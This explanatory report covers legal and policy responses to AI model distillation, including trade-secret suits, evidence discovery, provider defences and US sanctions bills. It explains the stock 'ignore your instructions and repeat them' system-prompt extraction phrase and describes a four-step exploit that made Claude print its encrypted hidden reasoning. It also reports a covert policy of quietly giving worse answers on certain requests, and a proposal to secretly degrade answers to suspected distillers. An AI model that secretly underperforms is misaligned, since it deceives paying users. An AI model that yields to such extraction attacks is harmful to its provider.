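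According to xAI, Li deleted his browser history and system logs, and renamed and compressed the files before uploading them. The company also says he admitted the theft in a handwritten document, with his lawyer present. If he did, the admission is far better evidence than any log, because it shows both that he copied the files and that he knew it was wrong.

The accusation centres on what Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) calls xAI's "entire code base". A model's source code contains the instructions for building, training and running it. A rival with the code but not the weights would still have to train the model but could avoid many expensive mistakes.

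Judge Rita Lin issued a temporary restraining order on September 2. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) required Li to:

- give up his personal devices and online accounts for up to 14 days, so that examiners could find and remove xAI's files
- provide his passwords and a written list of every place he had kept the files
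- destroy nothing
- answer written questions under oath within seven days and give oral testimony within ten
- stay out of generative AI work at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI had confirmed that the files were gone.

The day before xAI sued, FBI agents searched Li's home, car and hotel room and seized three phones, several computers and a flash drive, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*. Li learned that he was the subject of a criminal investigation. His lawyers argued that the Fifth Amendment protected him from having to provide a list of storage locations, because the list would amount to a confession that he had the files.

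On September 9 Lin ruled that he had to testify but could refuse to answer individual questions. She also let xAI start seeking records from third parties. In an American civil case, a jury may hold a refusal to answer against the person who refuses. Companies have no Fifth Amendment privilege, so a laboratory accused of distillation could not use it to withhold its training records.

Neither the temporary restraining order nor Lin's later rulings in xAI's case against OpenAI decided whether Li had stolen anything.

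### When is a hiring company responsible?

In September 2025 xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had poached employees to get xAI's secrets. Eight people had left for OpenAI in quick succession, and xAI said some had taken source code or other confidential material. OpenAI (2025) called this another in a series of meritless lawsuits by Musk. It said Li had never worked at OpenAI, and that a supposedly suspicious link from its recruiter led to a packet about employee benefits.

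Before the hearing on OpenAI's motion to dismiss, Lin gave her provisional views in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026). A hiring company could be responsible if it acquired, disclosed or used the secrets itself, or if it directed or encouraged an employee to take them. It could also be responsible if an employee used them after joining, as part of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

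xAI's allegations did not fit any of these descriptions. OpenAI's recruiter had talked to Li over the encrypted app Signal and reacted with "nw!" to an unknown message at around the time of one of his downloads. Lin did not think this showed that OpenAI had encouraged him to steal code. She went through the former employees one at a time:

| Former employee | What xAI alleged | Why this was not enough |
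|---|---|---|
| Li | Downloaded source code while OpenAI was recruiting him | He never worked at OpenAI |
| Jimmy Fraiture, an engineer | Copied source code to a personal device about a month before starting at OpenAI | No facts suggested that he used it there |
| A finance executive | Responded with hostility when xAI asked for a leaving certificate | People can be hostile to a former employer for many reasons |
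| Two other employees | Shared information with an unnamed third party | It might not have been a trade secret, and nothing showed they had shared it as part of their work for OpenAI |
| Another employee | Tried to get into xAI's information | The attempt failed |

Lin wrote that if copying files before changing jobs were enough to sue the new employer, every company would risk a lawsuit whenever a new employee had secretly taken something. She called that standard "a hair's breadth away" from making companies liable for mere possession.

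Lin dismissed the case on February 24, 2026, but allowed xAI to rewrite its complaint. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026). When xAI asked for six months to investigate, Lin refused, saying the company should have done so before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

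Judge Lin dismissed the new version of xAI's lawsuit on June 15, this time without permission to try again. xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to steal, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) summarised her reasoning that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. In July xAI gave notice of an appeal to the Ninth Circuit (MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026)). Hours later, OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*.

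xAI's early success against Li made its case against OpenAI harder. After Lin barred him from generative AI work there, OpenAI withdrew its job offer, so he never had a chance to use the files in its service. Sarah Tishler of Beck Reed Riden points out this tension but thinks that xAI probably had to protect itself. I​t is hard to see what else a company could do while its code sat in a departing engineer's account.

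An employer may be easier to hold responsible for its employees' conduct in a distillation case. Li allegedly took files before he had a new employer, whereas Anthropic says that people already working at Chinese laboratories opened accounts and collected Claude's answers. If the attribution is right and collecting the answers was part of their jobs, their employers face a much greater risk of liability than OpenAI did. A laboratory that bought transcripts from a data vendor could still argue that it didn't take anything or tell anyone else to.

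### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

OpenEvidence, an American company whose AI system answers doctors' medical questions, sued its Canadian competitor Pathway Medical in a Massachusetts federal court in February 2025. OpenEvidence alleged that someone at Pathway had used another clinician's registration number to get access, then tried to make the system reveal its system prompt. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company writes for its model and usually hides from customers. In a typical attempt to extract one, the user tells the model to ignore its instructions and then repeat them.

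OpenEvidence argued that this was trade secret theft. The case ended without a ruling on that claim, so it is still unclear under American law whether clever prompting can be theft.

Pathway's argument has some merit. If a chatbot has thousands of users and reveals its instructions to anyone who asks, the company may not have taken reasonable steps to keep those instructions secret. Asking a product questions also looks like reverse engineering, which trade-secret law allows. OpenEvidence's stronger argument is the alleged false registration, which would make the access improper even if the prompts were not. It would be much harder to sue a doctor who entered the same prompts under their own name.

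OpenEvidence would also have had to prove that the system revealed its real instructions. Models sometimes produce plausible but false instructions when asked for them, so a log of the prompts would not have been enough. The company would have needed to compare the logged reply with the instructions in use that day. The same check would apply if Anthropic claimed that a distiller had extracted Claude's hidden reasoning.

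### Why there is no ruling on distillation

Anthropic made its accusations against Chinese laboratories in public and to two senators, and OpenAI made its own to a House committee. Neither route requires the accused to disclose its records or leads to a court judgment.

Anthropic likely has several reasons to avoid court. The damages could be small, and the accused laboratories' records are mostly in China. In a lawsuit, Moonshot's lawyers could demand the account details and attribution methods that Anthropic has not published, and could ask whether Anthropic had ever trained on anyone else's model. Losing would be worse than not suing, because a ruling that distillation is lawful would encourage others to do it.

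### How a court obtains the evidence

An American court can make a company hand over records that outside investigators never see. The accuser usually has to survive a motion to dismiss first, which requires some facts suggesting that the records will contain evidence. Those facts are hard to get because the proof that a rival used stolen material is in the rival's own records. The requirement protects companies from competitors who would sue just to look through their files.

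Tishler suggests that accusers look for signs visible from outside. In WeRide v. Kun Huang, a 2019 case about self-driving cars, a former WeRide chief executive's new company demonstrated advanced driving ten weeks after an employee left WeRide. WeRide's expert said nobody could have developed it independently in that time. The new company also put its radar in the unusual position that WeRide's code required. The judge found this enough for a preliminary injunction. In a case against the software company ZWCAD, the accuser pointed to identical quirks and bugs, much as OpenBMB pointed to the mistakes that Llama3-V shared with MiniCPM.

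Rapid development is a less useful sign of copying in AI, where laboratories release better models every few months. It can also be used to argue against copying, as when Moonshot's defenders said two weeks was too short to build K3 from Fable's answers.

Once a dispute is likely, both sides have to preserve relevant records, and an accuser can send a letter reminding the other side of this duty before it sues. A judge can also order a company to keep specific records. In May 2025, a judge in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. That obligation ended later that year, but the court later ordered OpenAI to produce 20 million conversations with the users' identities removed.

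The next step is to inspect the training data. Authors who sued OpenAI over its use of their books reached an agreement that let their experts examine its training data in a secure room, on a computer with no internet connection. In a distillation case, a similar inspection could show whether the accused company trained its model on outputs from the accuser's model, which the accuser's own logs cannot prove.

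Suppose a court lets an expert search the training files of Birch, the company that saved 90,000 of Alder's answers. The expert finds 62,000 of them, or 69%, in a folder for a trial model that Birch abandoned, and almost none in the data for the model it released. Birch trained on Alder's answers, but Alder's claim about the released model fails. As a control, the expert should also search for answers that Alder's model wrote but never sent to anyone, because short solutions to common programming problems will turn up in any developer's data, and a few such matches would not be evidence of copying.

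The search would miss some uses of Alder's model. If Birch paraphrased the answers, the expert would have to look for similar passages instead of exact copies. If Birch used Alder's model only to grade its own model's work, the files might contain scores but none of Alder's text, and the evidence would be in the training scripts.

Tishler doubts that anyone could trace a stolen file's effect on a finished model, since even the builders do not fully understand how their models work. This problem is serious for stolen source code but less so for distillation. An expert can check whether Claude's answers are in a model's training data without understanding how the model works. Measuring their effect on performance is harder, but laboratories often train a model with and without a new dataset to see whether the data helps. Birch's own test results might therefore show how much it gained.

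Protective orders let rivals exchange this material. A judge can restrict the most sensitive files to outside lawyers and approved experts, so Alder's engineers never read Birch's code. The public may not be able to read the evidence either.

The judge can also appoint a neutral expert, although American judges seldom do. This could be useful when both models are secret. Each company would give its weights to the expert, who would compare them and report the result, and neither company would see the other's weights.

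Under the federal rules, the consequences of destroying electronic records depend on intent. If a court finds that a party destroyed them deliberately, it can tell the jury to assume the records were unfavourable to that party, or it can end the case in the other side's favour. If the loss was careless, the court can only do what is needed to repair the harm. In WeRide, the defendants wiped laptops, deleted email accounts and moved to an app with disappearing messages. In 2020 the judge entered a default against them, so they lost without a trial on whether they had used the code.

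Judges can also punish a refusal to cooperate as contempt. Faegre Drinker (2026), an American law firm, describes a case in which a restraining order required a forensic examination of a device. The defendants resisted, and the judge ordered them to explain why they should not be held in contempt. The firm also warns that courts may treat an AI agent's continued access to disputed information as use by the person who runs the agent. A defendant who deletes his own copy but leaves his agents connected to another may still be violating the order.

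### When the defendant is abroad

These powers depend on the court having authority over the defendant. An American accuser must first show a sufficient connection between a foreign laboratory and the United States, which is easier if the laboratory sells there or agreed to terms that name an American court. The accuser must then formally deliver the lawsuit. In China, delivery normally goes through the Ministry of Justice and can take many months, during which the laboratory may delete or move its records.

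China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to a foreign court without official approval. An American judge can order a party to produce the data anyway and penalise it for refusing. But a laboratory with no American customers or assets can ignore the case, and the accuser would then win by default without learning what was in the training data.

Some evidence will be in the United States whatever the defendant does. The accuser can seek records from American cloud hosts, payment companies and resellers, just as Lin let xAI seek records from third parties in Li's case. Such records could greatly strengthen the evidence of who controlled the accounts, but they are unlikely to include a Chinese laboratory's training files.

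A Chinese court would have authority over a Chinese defendant. But Chinese courts have no equivalent of the broad exchange of documents in American lawsuits. A party can ask a judge to preserve or collect particular evidence, but it mostly has to gather its own. Douyin could do so if its rival's model was inside an app that anyone could download, as seems likely. Anthropic could also download a Chinese laboratory's published weights, but it could not tell from them whose answers the laboratory had trained on.

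## What do companies and governments do besides going to court?

AI companies mostly respond to suspected distillation by making it more expensive or by making their models' answers less useful for training. The US government has issued accusations and warnings and is considering new laws, but by early December 2026 it apparently had not sanctioned anyone for distillation.

### Bans, identity checks and regional limits

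A provider can close a distiller's account within minutes, but the distiller can open another, so bans work mainly by raising the cost of each answer. The campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February averaged about 670 exchanges per account. If a new false account costs $5 and an answer costs 3 cents, replacing the account every 670 exchanges adds about three-quarters of a cent, or 25%, to the cost of each answer. To double the cost, Anthropic would have to close accounts after about 170 exchanges. It would then have much less behaviour to judge each customer by, and would ban more honest customers by mistake.

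Identity checks make false accounts harder to create. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking some API customers for a government-issued identity document before they could use its most advanced models. Anthropic has tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which are the most common routes for opening fraudulent accounts, according to longform.social. Honest customers lose time and privacy, and some cannot provide an accepted document.

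Regional limits bar customers in whole countries. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on customers in China to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by Chinese companies. This stops a Chinese laboratory from openly buying access through a subsidiary in Singapore, but it also excludes Chinese-owned businesses that have never trained a model. The limits also push programmers in China towards the proxy services that help hide distillers.

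### Hiding the reasoning

Google's Gemini used to show customers its full reasoning. Nathan Lambert suggests in Interconnects that Google probably hid it for fear of distillation, and points out that prominent early research on reasoning had been built on Gemini. The *s1* study was one example. When the reasoning is hidden, customers lose a way to check how a model reached its answer. Showing a summary instead is a compromise, but the student models in *The Distillation Game* still learned something from summaries.

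Hiding the reasoning is also technically awkward, because a model often needs its earlier reasoning to continue a task. Anthropic gives each customer the reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer's software sends it back with the next request. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes how distillers got around the encryption:

1. The distiller asks a question and receives Claude's answer with the encrypted reasoning.
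2. It edits an earlier part of the conversation.
3. It returns the edited conversation with the encrypted reasoning still attached.
4. Claude, which can read the decrypted reasoning, prints it.

When a customer sends a model's reasoning back, Anthropic's servers now check that it comes with the same instructions, tools and messages that produced it. If anything has changed, the request fails unless the customer has chosen to let Anthropic remove the reasoning and continue without it. The rule covers everyone on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but on several other models it covers only API accounts created since August 31, 2026, because Anthropic sees the most distillation-related abuse from new accounts. On some models, only the account that received the reasoning or a linked account can send it back, so a distiller can't easily move its collection to a new account after a ban.

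Many honest developers also use software that edits conversations, for example by shortening old messages to save space or adding a tool halfway through a task. They have to rewrite that software or let Claude continue without its earlier reasoning, which Anthropic says can greatly increase the number of tokens they pay for. Anthropic has not published figures on how much distillation the rule has stopped. The rule also doesn't stop prompts that ask Claude to explain its reasoning in the visible answer, as Alibaba's allegedly did.

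### Sharing warnings

A distiller banned by Anthropic can move to OpenAI or Google. The three companies can warn one another through the Frontier Model Forum, for instance by sharing network addresses or the wording of a repeated prompt. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an April Bloomberg report that they were sharing little because they were unsure what competition law allows competitors to exchange.

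US officials addressed a similar worry in 2014 by stating that competition law should not block legitimate sharing of information about cyberattacks. Congress wrote a protection for such sharing into law in 2015. The Law Reform Institute, where the Just Security article's author works, has asked for the same protection for sharing information about distillation. Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks also proposed amending the annual defence bill to address collaboration against AI security risks. Their amendment uses the 2015 act's definition of competition law (U.S. Senate).

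Sharing warnings can also spread mistakes. If Anthropic wrongly flags a software company and the other leading American providers act on the warning, the company could lose access to all their models at once. Providers could reduce this risk by investigating warnings before banning anyone. The Frontier Model Forum says it wants to raise awareness without discouraging legitimate use, including authorised distillation.

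### Making answers poor training data

In *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025), Yash Savani and colleagues introduced a method that keeps a model's answers readable but makes them less useful for training another model. When several next tokens would be acceptable, the provider favours those that would train the other model badly.

The provider doesn't have the distiller's student model, so it uses a small model of its own as a stand-in. Before answering any questions, it makes two slightly altered copies of the stand-in. It shifts one copy's weights in the direction that makes it worse at a test task, such as mathematics, and shifts the other's the opposite way. For each possible next token $x$, it then calculates

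$$\Delta(x) = \frac{\log p_{\text{worse}}(x) - \log p_{\text{better}}(x)}{2\varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the shift. If the worse copy gives the token a higher probability than the better copy does, training on that token should push a student towards the worse copy. The provider then picks its next token from the adjusted probabilities

$$q(x) \propto p_T(x)^{1/\tau}\, e^{\lambda\Delta(x)}$$

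Here $p_T(x)$ is the teacher's own probability, $\tau$ is the temperature, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the protection. At $\lambda = 0$, the teacher generates text normally.

Suppose any of three words would make a sensible sentence, and the teacher, at a temperature of 1, gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. If the values of $\lambda\Delta$ are −0.5, 0.5 and 0, the adjusted probabilities are 38%, 52% and 10%, so the second word becomes the most likely.

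But some tokens, such as digits, have to be right. If the teacher assigns 99.9% probability to the correct digit, the same adjustment raises the chance of a wrong digit from 0.1% to about 0.27%. Over 1,000 such digits, the expected number of errors rises from 1 to about 2.7. A higher $\lambda$ harms the student more but also makes the teacher's answers less accurate.

Savani and colleagues tested the method with a teacher of 7 billion weights, and a Qwen stand-in and a Llama student of about 3 billion weights each. Students trained on the altered reasoning did much worse at mathematics than students trained on ordinary reasoning, even when the teacher's accuracy was about the same. The protection therefore worked on a student from a different model family than the stand-in, but nobody has shown that it works on a student as large as Kimi K3. It also requires two extra calculations with the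 stand-in for every token.

In 2026 Xinhang Ma and colleagues reported a simpler approach in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*. They instructed a language model to rewrite the teacher's reasoning to make it less useful for training. This greatly reduced what students learned while maintaining or improving the teacher's accuracy. That is a better trade-off, if it holds for large models and for distillers who know about the method. Neither approach protects much if the distiller discards the reasoning and keeps only correct final answers, and a distiller could also have another model rewrite the text.

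### Secretly giving suspects worse answers

In their September 2026 advisory, NSA, CISA and the FBI recommended that providers secretly alter the answers they give suspected distillers. According to SecureWorld, the options include less thorough reasoning, a different but correct line of reasoning, and changes of style. The agencies argued that a distiller who knew about the change would find a way around it, but they wanted providers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators.

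The objection to secretly giving suspected customers worse answers is that providers will sometimes suspect the wrong customer. If a provider closes an account by mistake, the customer can complain, and the provider learns that its detector made an error. A customer that secretly gets worse answers may blame its own prompts or ship faulty software. The provider hears nothing and may conclude that its detector is working well. SecureWorld adds that any honest customer with heavy traffic may now wonder whether its answers are worse than they should be.

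Professional distillers are better placed than honest customers to notice a degraded model. Suppose a model normally solves 80% of a set of problems and the degraded version solves 70%. A distiller could send about 330 problems through old accounts and the same number through new ones, and the difference would be about three times its standard error. Someone with thousands of accounts could easily send that many requests, but an ordinary customer has neither a second set of accounts nor a reason to run the test. If the model instead gave a different but correct explanation, the change would be harder to detect and would harm customers less.

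Anthropic had already tried secretly degrading a model's help for another purpose. When it released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, it disclosed on one page of a 319-page document that the model would quietly give less effective help with building frontier AI systems. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers were furious, and Lambert called losing access to his tools in this way "appalling".

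Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day. Willison (2026) quotes its explanation that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because users can probe them, while invisible ones can be narrower and produce few false alarms. Anthropic called its choice "the wrong tradeoff". It later revised a document to say that Fable would instead switch to an older Opus model for these requests, and it told users when the model switched.

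Anthropic's separate safeguard against distillation had been visible from the start. When Fable 5 detected a suspected attempt, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. The Context's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported that such switches, including those triggered by the cybersecurity and biology safeguards, occurred in under 5% of sessions. When the switch is visible, a distiller learns that the provider has noticed, but an honest customer can also object or go elsewhere.

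The June 9 release also affects the dispute over Kimi K3. Randy Xian's defence assumed that Fable became public on July 1. If Moonshot had access from June 9, it had about five weeks before K3's release instead of two. That would make fine-tuning on Fable's answers more feasible but still leave little time for pre-training.

Secretly degrading a model's answers may also carry a legal risk. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy under which steering a model away from a correct answer without telling users can count as deception, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026). A customer who paid for Claude's best answer and secretly received a worse one could make a similar argument, although the proposal was not about distillation.

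### The White House memorandum and the diplomatic cable

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo, National Science and Technology Memorandum 4 (NSTM-4). He committed the administration to sharing information about distillation campaigns with American companies, helping them coordinate, and working with them on best practices. He also promised to "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable, but the memo imposed no penalties. Axios reported that Kratsios suggested better defences would eventually leave developers who depended on distillation with unreliable models.

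The next day the State Department reportedly told American diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It also sent Beijing a démarche, a formal diplomatic complaint. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, called the planned measures reasonable but too weak to stop Chinese laboratories, and compared them with two decades of ineffective responses to other intellectual property theft. He thought tighter controls on chip exports would do more. He also noted that Trump was about to meet Xi Jinping, which may explain why the memo did not mention export controls.

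In June, Trump signed another memorandum, NSPM-11, mainly about military use of AI. It also directed agencies to protect frontier models from Chinese distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

### Two bills in Congress

Two bills would go further. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) came first, followed by the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), known as the BLADE Act. The table lists both as introduced.

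| | House bill (H.R. 8283) | Senate bill (S. 5252) |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | April 15, 2026 | August 5, 2026 |
| Progress | Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43–0 | With the Banking Committee |
| Department that names attackers | State | Commerce |
| Entity List | Officials vote on whether to add them | Commerce must add them |
| Freezing of assets | The president may order it | The president must order it |
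| Waiver | Not needed | The president may waive either penalty in the national interest |

The bills define a "model extraction attack" in almost the same words. It means extracting a closed model's capabilities without authorisation in order to replicate, develop, train or improve another model, if the person doing it also does at least one of these things:

1. gets around access controls, identity checks or regional limits
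2. uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials
3. breaks terms that specifically forbid using the outputs to build another model.

Officials could infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of requests, a focus on particular abilities, coordinated accounts, or timing that matches another model's development schedule. They would not have to show that anyone trained a model on the answers, or that the training improved it. If Birch were a Chinese company, Alder's logs of 60 accounts and 90,000 prompts might be enough, even if Birch had abandoned the trial model it trained on the answers. This approach avoids the hardest questions of proof, but it relies on signals such as release dates, which often match by chance.

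In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supports the House bill but objects that the third condition gives private contracts too much power, because companies write their own terms, change them often and forbid some harmless things. Maldonado would require both deliberate account fraud and a systematic effort to extract a model's abilities, and would explicitly protect academic research and security testing. This narrower test would still cover the campaigns Anthropic describes, but not a foreign researcher who used her own name and broke a term she had overlooked.

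Both bills apply only to foreigners. A French company could qualify as an attacker, but xAI could not, even though Musk testified that it had partly distilled OpenAI's models. The bills also cover foreign resellers who knowingly help people in China get around regional limits. As worded, the Senate bill would require the president to freeze the US assets of a Chinese reseller named in the assessment, even if all its customers were students, unless he issued a waiver. A service that only helps people hide their location so they can express themselves freely would be exempt.

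The Senate bill is stricter than its sponsors' description of it. Senator Bill Hagerty's office announced that it would "authorize" export controls and sanctions, but the text says that officials "shall" impose them. A Just Security article about the House bill argues that mandatory sanctions would weaken the government's bargaining position, because the president could no longer delay sanctions or offer to drop them if a laboratory changed its behaviour. The Senate bill includes a waiver that restores some of that freedom.

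The House bill's Entity List provision has a different weakness. It covers only attacks that happen after officials finish their first assessment. They must finish it within 180 days of the bill becoming law and vote by day 210. If they used all the time allowed, the vote would cover about a month of attacks and none of the campaigns that prompted the bill. Earlier attackers could still have their assets frozen.

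Penalties could also hurt American companies. A Just Security article warns that cloud providers would have to screen more customers, and that an asset freeze could disrupt firms whose products use Chinese open-weight models. For instance, if the government froze Moonshot's assets, Cursor might be unable to continue the commercial arrangement behind Composer 2.

Neither bill appears to have become law. In June the advocacy group FDD Action (2026) pushed Congress to add the House bill to the annual defence bill, which always passes. On December 3 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to add three bills on chip exports to the defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) does not report that a distillation bill was among them. Scott co-sponsored the BLADE Act, so if it was left out, that would not mean he opposed it.

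On November 20 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that again recommended penalizing what it called illicit extraction. The report is mostly about American companies' growing use of Chinese open-weight models, so it combines an accusation about how the models were made with concerns about how they behave.

### Which sanctions rest on distillation?

The US government could punish distillers under existing law. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* notes that the think tank recommended in March that the government consider using the Entity List and the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022. But the act covers significant theft of trade secrets, so to use it, officials would have to decide that a chatbot's answers can contain trade secrets.

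Reuters reported in June 2026 that a panel of officials had agreed in 2025 to add DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, but that the Trump administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) described a case against DeepSeek that included alleged support for China's military and intelligence services. The decision to wait is therefore poor evidence of how strong the distillation accusation is, and it shows that diplomacy can stop a listing even after officials have agreed on it.

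*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US had not put any Chinese developer of open-weight models on the list over distillation. On November 23 the Commerce Department added Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore, and six other entities in South-East Asia. The stated reason was a risk that the entities would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, not distillation, although the listing followed Anthropic's accusations against Alibaba.

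Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* that Apex paid a company called Megaspeed up to nearly $474 million in June 2024, and that Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia chips began within a week. Someone close to Alibaba said the money was a deposit for rented computing power. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips.

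In October, the State Department acted against Linwei Ding's company and others connected with it. This is the closest thing to a sanction for taking AI technology, though the case did not involve a model's answers.

### China's response

Chinese officials have rejected the accusations at every stage. On September 9, after the advisory, the commerce ministry said that the claims had no factual or legal grounds and that distillation is a neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The ministry's legal point has some merit, and the US agencies also accept that the technique is neutral.

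China has also threatened to retaliate. China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) carried a warning to Washington on July 27. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reports that in September Beijing threatened "countermeasures" if the US tried to hold back Chinese AI models. The threat is credible because China has its own blacklist of foreign companies and controls most of the world's processing of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for electronics and weapons. A threat to retaliate is weak evidence about whether the accusations are true, because a government would want to protect its companies either way.

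### What the accused can contest

The government needs less proof to sanction a company than a court needs to rule against it, and a provider needs even less to close an account.

| Decision | Proof needed | How the accused can contest it |
|---|---|---|
| Account ban | Whatever the provider's terms require, often only suspicion | Appeal to the provider, or sue for breach of contract |
| Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts | Write to the officials who made the decision |
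| Freezing of assets | Reason to believe that the legal conditions are met | Ask the Treasury to reconsider, then sue |
| Civil judgment | More likely than not | See the evidence, question witnesses and appeal |

Providers usually give banned customers little explanation, because details would help distillers avoid detection. An honest customer can send its records and ask for a review, but it may not know which behaviour to explain.

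A company on the Entity List can request removal in writing, but the reviewing officials must approve it unanimously, whereas a majority is enough to add a company. US law limits lawsuits against export-control decisions, so a judge may never examine the facts. Courts can review asset freezes more fully, though they tend to defer to the government on national security and may consider classified evidence that the company cannot see.

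Xiaomi, one of the laboratories in Anthropic's September report, won a court case against the US government over a different list. In January 2021 the Pentagon named it a Chinese military company, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. The Pentagon relied partly on an award to Xiaomi's founder and on the company's investments in 5G and AI. Xiaomi could challenge this reasoning because it was able to see it. In March a federal judge found the evidence inadequate and suspended the restrictions, and the Pentagon then dropped the designation.

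Under the two distillation bills, officials would publish a list of attackers but could not reveal an AI company's confidential information without its permission. Neither bill as introduced gives the accused a hearing or a way to apply for removal from the list. A writer in Just Security thinks the list and the reports to Congress would still make the process more open than ordinary sanctions, which often rest on secret evidence. Maldonado wants the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each name on the list. If the summary gave dates, accounts and the model allegedly trained, an accused laboratory could show that an employee had acted alone or that the model came out before the requests began.

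Alibaba has promised to use "all legal avenues" against Apex's listing. The Commerce Department has not made its specific findings public, so Alibaba may first have to find out what Apex is accused of doing.
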